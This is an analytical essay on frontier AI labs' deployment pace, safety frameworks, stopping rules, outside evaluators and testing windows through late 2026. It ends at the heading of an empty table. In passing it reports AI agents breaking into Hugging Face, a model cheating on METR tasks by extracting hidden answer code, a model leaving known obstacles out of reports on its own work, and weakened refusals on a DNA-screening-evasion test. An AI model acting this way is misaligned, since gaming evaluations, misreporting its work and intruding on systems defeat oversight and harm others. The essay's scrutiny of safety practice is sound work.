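In July 2026 OpenAI used the term "iterative deployment" for lessons from a model that only its own staff had used. Four months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it wrote that it was pacing both development and release, and that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Between 2025 and the end of 2026, OpenAI's emphasis shifted from what a release teaches about the next model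 to what the company must know about a model before releasing it.

### Did OpenAI rewrite the history of GPT-2?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research and took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, objected to how the 2025 statement used that episode. In it, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

According to Nolan, Brundage praised most of the statement but wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, that many security experts had thanked the company, and that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

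He also suspected that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that the company would treat concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 supports Brundage's account of the history. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the full model and did not mention how suddenly AGI might arrive. In partial defence of OpenAI, it also wrote that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, and it treated GPT-2 as an early attempt, which does resemble practising on a weak model. But someone who expects gradual progress could want that practice just as much.

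Brundage slightly overstates the continuity, though. GPT-2 was a staged release of one finished model, and OpenAI held back the best version for nine months. Iterative deployment doesn't require a wait like that. Nolan points out that OpenAI didn't mention staged deployment in the 2025 statement. The company discussed limited access only as an option if a future model's risks became unacceptable.

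OpenAI seems to have edited the passage soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz quoted a version where the old view led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". Nolan was already quoting "outsized" on 7 March. OpenAI did later release the model, so adding "initially" corrects an error, but neither change addresses Brundage's objection.

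His claim about the burden of proof is partly right. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model because of harm that might happen, then widened access over the following months as little sign of that harm appeared. By 2025 release was the default, and OpenAI would look for ways to limit a model if its risks became "unacceptable even relative to benefits". But OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, even when those risks are far from deployment, so the statement allows early caution but does not require it.

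In 2026 OpenAI shifted the burden of proof back towards showing safety when it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company says it strengthened these requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Brundage had feared that OpenAI would wait for visible danger before acting, and this change came after visible harm.

### What would make OpenAI stop

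A stopping rule is harder for a company to abandon unnoticed than its stated reasons, which it can change without breaking a promise. Governments and researchers have come to expect such rules. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* treats being prepared to pause development or deployment as part of scaling up responsibly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share.

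OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds.

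| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | The model opens a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent |
| Biology | It gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Self-improvement | It is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher | It fully automates AI research, shown for example by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |
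| What OpenAI must do | Put adequate safeguards in place before release, and secure the model during development | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

The last cell holds a real stopping rule, and it applies to training as well as release. But the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a standard OpenAI itself writes. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework while it assessed whether Astra had reached that level. It had also paused internal work on Astra until the model met stricter security controls, so the warning changed what the company did. But OpenAI was working out the rule's details when it already had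 the model, which is when commercial pressure is greatest.

OpenAI's executives also make the final decision. They can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework asks the group to look for recommendations that reduce the risk with as little disruption as possible. This is sensible in most cases, but it gives a cautious reviewer one more thing to justify.

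Many harms that releases reveal could never trigger these rules. To be tracked, an ability has to threaten severe new harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The spam and abusive role-play that OpenAI found among GPT-3's early users wouldn't qualify, and neither would a chatbot that slowly makes some people dependent on it. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that it didn't meet the criteria, and now handles it through other policies. In May 2026 it published a separate governance framework, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, which covers the related risk of harmful manipulation.

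OpenAI has given two accounts of how these rules relate to iterative deployment. In a progress report before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) named iterative deployment as one of the framework's foundations. Two months later, a footnote to the new version of the framework called past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but added that new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The footnote is more accurate, because a developer cannot wait for users to cause an engineered pandemic before learning how to prevent the first one.

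### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI weaken its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, presents this as a response to changes in the risk landscape. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

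- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

A decent argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience legitimate users.

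The problem is that the clause allows standards to fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. If a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 40, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 41. If another rival then releases one with safeguards that score 20, the limit falls to 21. The limit therefore depends on the least careful developer, and only the first condition, which OpenAI assesses itself, prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards that far.

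The clause's best safeguard is the duty to acknowledge a change publicly, because outsiders would then know that OpenAI had used the clause. But a rival's carelessness could also influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to make a special announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

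### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's rules used to be stricter on this point. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required protections for each level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describe the earlier policy as required protections backed by a commitment to pause.

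Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

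Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if an AI system can compress two years of past AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that any developer of it make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and regular reports that at least one disinterested outside expert will review. These measures are useful, but they fall well short of the recommendation, so Anthropic is in effect guaranteeing less than it believes safety requires.

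Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments". It admits that the goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and says it will try not to lower them just because it has missed them. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easier to achieve than a measured reduction in risk.

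Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that its competitors also had robust protections. If competitors were advancing with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay". Tech Newsday concludes that no major laboratory still has a binding public commitment to halt. OpenAI's rule for Critical models does use the word "halt", so that conclusion holds only if "binding" means enforceable by someone outside the company.

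Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business plans.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. This reason is unflattering, so it is unlikely to be a pretext. Anthropic also made the change before any model had required a pause, which by the timing test counts less against it than a change in the week of a launch would.

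Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge to pause is also damaging. Such a pledge is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, which happens mainly because competitors keep going. Anthropic dropped the pledge because it foresaw exactly that situation. Anyone who had treated the original policy as a binding commitment now knows that the company could abandon it and face only some bad publicity.

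### Safety cases

A stopping rule lets work continue unless a test detects danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the work is safe before it can continue. In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it would make safety cases for training new models, and by November it had made them part of its process.

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, because their controls would stop it even if it tried, or because it is unlikely to try. The first argument is the simplest, but it gets weaker with each generation of models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its confidence had until then come from its models' limitations. In August 2026 it found that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. For a model like that, it has to rely more on controls and on the model's behaviour, and evidence about either is harder to obtain.

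A safety case depends less on its wording than a threshold does, because a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. But it constrains a developer only if someone can reject it. OpenAI writes its own safety cases, and its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that the proposal might not be enough but would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

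Other conditions remain statements of principle. In September OpenAI said the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* adds that OpenAI wants the decision to depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Few could object to this principle, but it is hard to tell from it when anyone would have to stop. The Preparedness Framework's figure of five times the 2024 speed is cruder but easier to check.

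### How outsiders score the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written rules of 12 companies. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked them all for consistency.

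| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
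| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row is the most useful standard because it doesn't depend on a comparison with nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing rule on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

OpenAI's first argument for iterative deployment is that it reveals risks nobody had foreseen. Yet none of the 12 companies had a written process for identifying new kinds of risk, and all scored between 0% and 10% on this. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, and developers do study misuse elsewhere, as OpenAI's 2022 post shows. But a company that relied on release to find unknown dangers could be expected to write down how it looks for them and how a discovery would affect the next decision.

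They also found a case that fits what we would expect if companies chose the strategy because it was convenient. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's threshold. The final framework came out in August without the thresholds. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for publishing them.

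Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The scores also depend on judgement, and other raters disagree. One places Google DeepMind well above Meta, partly because it considers more than the frameworks. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. The soft goals in its new roadmap would probably lower the score, and the outside reviews might raise it.

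The scores also don't measure compliance. Reading a company's documents can reveal that a reason changed, as with revenue after 2020, or that a rule is missing, as with slow harms to users, but not whether the company will follow the rules it has. OpenAI's promise to halt development, for example, would have the same wording whether the company meant to obey it or to rewrite it.

Outsiders can sometimes see when a company breaks a promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues count 12 that had done so and six that had not. Even when a breach is visible, the penalty is small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. At the annualized revenue OpenAI gave for the end of 2025, it took in that much in less than half an hour.

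### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

People inside a company can see whether it follows its rules. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
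| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, talking to approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
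| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two organizations had not agreed on the scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model versions saved during training.

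Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims resemble the steps of a safety case, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases.

Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain what it was unable to assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such removals could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará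 investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Critics responded that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

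Tomek Korbak, since fired by OpenAI, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another dismissed safety researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni had asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

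OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Korbak and Balesni have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but their main point doesn't depend on their credibility. The published terms set agreed scopes, approved contacts and end dates, which don't fit any ordinary reading of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments and left out Altman's earlier pledge. He still welcomed it, because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the partners are credible. The assessors will also look at training and internal use, which outsiders testing a model shortly before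 launch can easily miss.

However, Mowshowitz observes that none of the programme's four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a large gap for judging whether the written rules bind. The closest thing to such a check is a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027. During it, Transluce would receive information on how test results influence the decision to release a model.

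## How fast models are released and how long they are tested

Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer follows its own rules, but they can see when it releases a model, and outside testers sometimes publish the dates when they had access. For iterative deployment, a developer needs enough time to test each model before release and to learn from that release before finishing the next model.

### The release timeline

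The table lists the models since August 2025 that improved on the best OpenAI had offered before, including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
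| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The median gap between releases is 56 days. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which came out on 12 November 2025. Adding it would split the longest gap into 97 and 29 days, and the median would still be 56.

It also leaves out cheaper models. Between the two Astras, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Counting those, it released new language models every 19 days on average. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, too soon for public use of GPT-6 Sol to have shaped it much.

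Doing the same for Anthropic takes more judgement because the company sells several lines of models at once. The dates up to June 2026 come from *Anthropic's large language models*, an unofficial list on systems-analysis.ru.

| Anthropic model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
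| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 |

The median here is 55 days. Opus 5, from July 2026, is excluded because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Sonnet 4.5, which beat Opus 4.1 on a standard coding test, is a borderline case, and without it the median would be 59 days.

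Anthropic used to release models at about half this rate. From the first Claude in March 2023 to Opus 4 in May 2025, the median gap between its main versions was 119 days. Its current median is almost the same as OpenAI's, although Anthropic has never made iterative deployment as central to its case as OpenAI has. This suggests that the market affects the pace of releases more than any theory of safety does.

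### Can lessons reach the next model in eight weeks?

Developers have less time to learn from a release than the gap between launches, because the next model has to be nearly finished when outsiders start testing it. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 April 2026, 28 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October, 53 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

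How much a developer can do in that time depends on the kind of repair. It can change a filter outside the model in days and retrain the model's refusals in weeks or less, but changing the data used for basic training takes much longer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 18 May 2026 as GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has little or no training data. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the public until July. Anything OpenAI learned from public use of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra therefore probably came too late to affect GPT-6.2 Astra's basic training data, and had to be applied through later training or external safeguards.

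OpenAI does quickly apply some lessons from one model to the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that people had found in earlier testing. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that use of one model can improve the tests for the next, although that use was again internal.

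A later model can also stop refusing requests that an earlier one refused. One SecureBio test asks a model to help get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to block dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, earlier pre-release versions had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that again refused every request. The filters in OpenAI's products blocked the requests throughout, so the public was never exposed, but SecureBio wants the model itself to refuse as well in case somebody gets around the filters.

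Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 also resisted jailbreaks less well than before until OpenAI adjusted it, and that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. He argues that even unchanged alignment test scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

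Eight weeks between flagship releases seems long enough to fix a known failure and check the fix, if the developer tests for it again every time. It is far too short to observe effects on schools, jobs or lonely users that take a year to show, because OpenAI would release about six more flagships in that time. The pace fits badly with one of OpenAI's own purposes for iterative deployment, giving society time to adapt.

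### From six months to a few days

The best-known figures on testing time come from journalists' sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models (summarised in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). Some testers expected to have less than a week with the reasoning model o3, while GPT-4's testers had up to six months. One person who knew the GPT-4 work said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing.

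OpenAI replied that automating some of its tests had let it spend less time on them, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. In 2024, the press reported that safety tests for GPT-4o took about a week and that OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before they began. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

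| Model | Time for testing | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Over six months between the end of training and release | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About a week | Press reports |
| o3 (April 2025) | Under a week for some testers | Unnamed source, via Windows Central |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Access from four weeks before release | METR |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One week, ending two weeks before release | SecureBio |
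| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Access from 22 days before release, with a final report four days before it | SecureBio |

These figures measure different things, so the fall from six months to a few days may have been less steep than it looks in the table. GPT-4's six months include the time OpenAI spent improving the model, while the later figures cover how long particular testers had access. The fairest comparison is between SecureBio's two rounds of testing, because the same organisation did similar work both times. The time from first access to final report grew from seven days for GPT-5.5 to 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

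OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between those two visits. The longer testing window afterwards counts somewhat in the company's favour, but it covers only one tester and one kind of risk, and the repair to the model's refusals took up part of it.

OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with both human and automated testing, but the part of the launch post that makes this claim does not give the period's length. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public 13 days later. SecureBio tested the model's abilities before the limited release and its biological safeguards only afterwards, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the later tests, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

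More time would not have solved every problem with evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals, and did not argue against release.

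Researchers who spoke to NPR were more pessimistic about testing in general. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything outside the test setting. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that developers have to learn from real use, but it is also a reason for caution about releasing quickly, because it means pre-release tests offer less assurance.

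### Automated tests and smaller steps

Automation can justify shorter testing, up to a point. SecureBio used a benchmark to find the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra in at most four days. But automated tests mainly help developers check for things somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester described abilities that people took two months to notice, and a faster computer would not necessarily have found them sooner. SecureBio still has virologists talk to the models themselves. For GPT-5.5, three virologists spent about 22 hours in total doing this.

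Developers can also test a model during training, so the testing done just before launch is only part of the total. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups test during training too, though it named no partners then (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). If that becomes normal, a short testing window before launch will be a weaker sign of how carefully a company tested.

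The other innocent explanation is that each new model is a smaller step and so needs less checking. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) reasons that because Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below the company's higher risk thresholds for weapons and for autonomous research, the weaker Sonnet 5.5 must be below them too. Anthropic tested the small model Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks with automated tests only, without the human experts and participants it uses for leading models.

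That is sensible for most small models, but a small model can sometimes outperform stronger ones at a particular task. On one part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both far stronger models overall. It struggled to turn those predictions into new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion probably stands, but a developer that skipped the test would have missed both results.

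The argument that each release is only a small step is weaker for OpenAI's flagships. In biology, SecureBio found mixed changes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and no clear jump. But GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Trager's condition for iterative deployment, frequent releases with little change between them, held for some abilities but not others in the same model.

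### Models without a system card

In April 2025, the same week it updated its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that other developers have also skipped such reports or published them months late. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose.

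OpenAI could have defended its decision on GPT-4.1 with the same reasoning that Anthropic used for Haiku 5.5. But Anthropic published its results, including the awkward one about RNA, so outsiders could judge whether the weaker model was safe by comparison. For GPT-4.1, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

The leading companies have since become more reliable about publishing system cards. The unofficial list of Anthropic's models shows a card for every model since November 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 are all dated the day their models were released. Publishing on the day of release is much better than publishing months later, but it leaves outsiders no time to object before people are using the model.

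### Launches and rivals' calendars

Developers often launch models suspiciously close together. The earliest important case is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Besides the engineering reason Brockman gave for the launch, OpenAI's leaders feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, according to press accounts from 2023. Anthropic had a chatbot by then, Claude, but was holding it back, so OpenAI may have hurried to beat a company that had chosen to wait.

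OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 a few hours before or after OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, as the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol came out on the same day.

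The February case alone is weak evidence of deliberate timing. Anthropic's ten releases in the table fall within about 330 working days, so any one OpenAI flagship had a 3% chance of falling on the same day as one of them. With eight flagships, the chance of at least one shared date was about one in five. The other cases make it more likely that the companies watch each other's release schedules, though there are now so many launches that some would coincide anyway.

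A company can time a launch to upstage a competitor and still test thoroughly, if it finishes its tests early and waits for a good day. The timing is worrying when the tests have to fit around the launch date. GPT-4o is the strongest example, because OpenAI launched it the day before Google's conference, after testing that reportedly lasted about a week. OpenAI might have picked the same date without the conference, but a party invitation reportedly went out before the tests, which suggests that the date did not depend on their results.

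Competition is easier to see in prices than in release dates. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level, 20% below its predecessor. Matching a rival's price is harmless because a company can change a price overnight without skipping any tests, but releasing a model earlier to keep up with a rival may mean testing it less.

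### Has the pace slowed since September 2026?

OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases. The 75 days between its last two flagship models are well above the median gap of 56 days, but the gap from April to July was 77 days, and it came before the incidents that led to the requirements. Government involvement may partly explain that earlier gap. According to Forkast, the United States cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June under a voluntary framework for safety evaluations.

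The rest of the industry shows little sign of slowing. Anthropic's latest gap between releases, 48 days, is shorter than its median. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and one of them, Neon, replaced Gemini 4 Argon for paying users of the Gemini app 36 days after Argon's release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagships within ten days, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. TecAdmin calls November one of the busiest months yet for leading AI models.

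OpenAI's longer gap also depends on a single decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Had the model come out on schedule, the gap after GPT-6 Astra would have been at most 58 days, about the same as before.

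## Products held back, restricted or withdrawn

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of its priorities than any release date, because the company gave up a planned launch. Developers have made several decisions of this kind since 2022, which differ most importantly in timing. Companies held some products back before they had harmed anyone outside the company, and withdrew or paused others after an accident or an outcry.

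Even a company that cares only about its business will act after an outcry, because by then the product is hurting its reputation and may bring lawsuits. Damage control can't explain why a company would hold back a model before anyone outside has complained. But holding a model back early can cost a company little revenue, as it did when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, which had no paying users.

### Why developers avoid withdrawing a model

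*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, limit how much anyone uses the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid some uses, or shut it down. All five require the developer to keep control of the model.

Developers have several reasons not to withdraw a model, the strongest of these measures. Withdrawal breaks the applications that customers have built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation. The developer loses revenue during the outage, and customers who switch to a rival may not come back. If its contracts don't clearly allow withdrawal, customers may also have a legal claim.

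Competition also discourages withdrawals, because a cautious company bears the whole cost while less cautious rivals gain its customers, at least until one of them has a serious accident. A developer may also reason that freely downloadable models will soon have the same abilities, so withdrawing its own would protect people only temporarily. O'Brien and his co-authors add that competition tempts developers to play down risks before release, which leaves more problems to correct afterwards.

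They suggest that developers can make withdrawal easier by switching customers back to an earlier model, compensating them, and reserving the right to restrict access in their contracts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and switched users back to the previous version.

Most of the costs of withdrawing a model grow as more customers come to depend on it. A developer that cancels a launch loses only future sales, but one that withdraws a model a year after release also breaks other companies' products. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which relies on developers correcting their mistakes after release, when doing so costs them the most. It also helps explain why developers usually restrict part of a model and keep selling the rest.

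### Ten decisions compared

The table's last column shows whether each of ten decisions was a costly signal, meaning one that would have been too expensive for a company that didn't care about safety.

| Decision | What the company gave up | What prompted it | Other motives that fit | Costly signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
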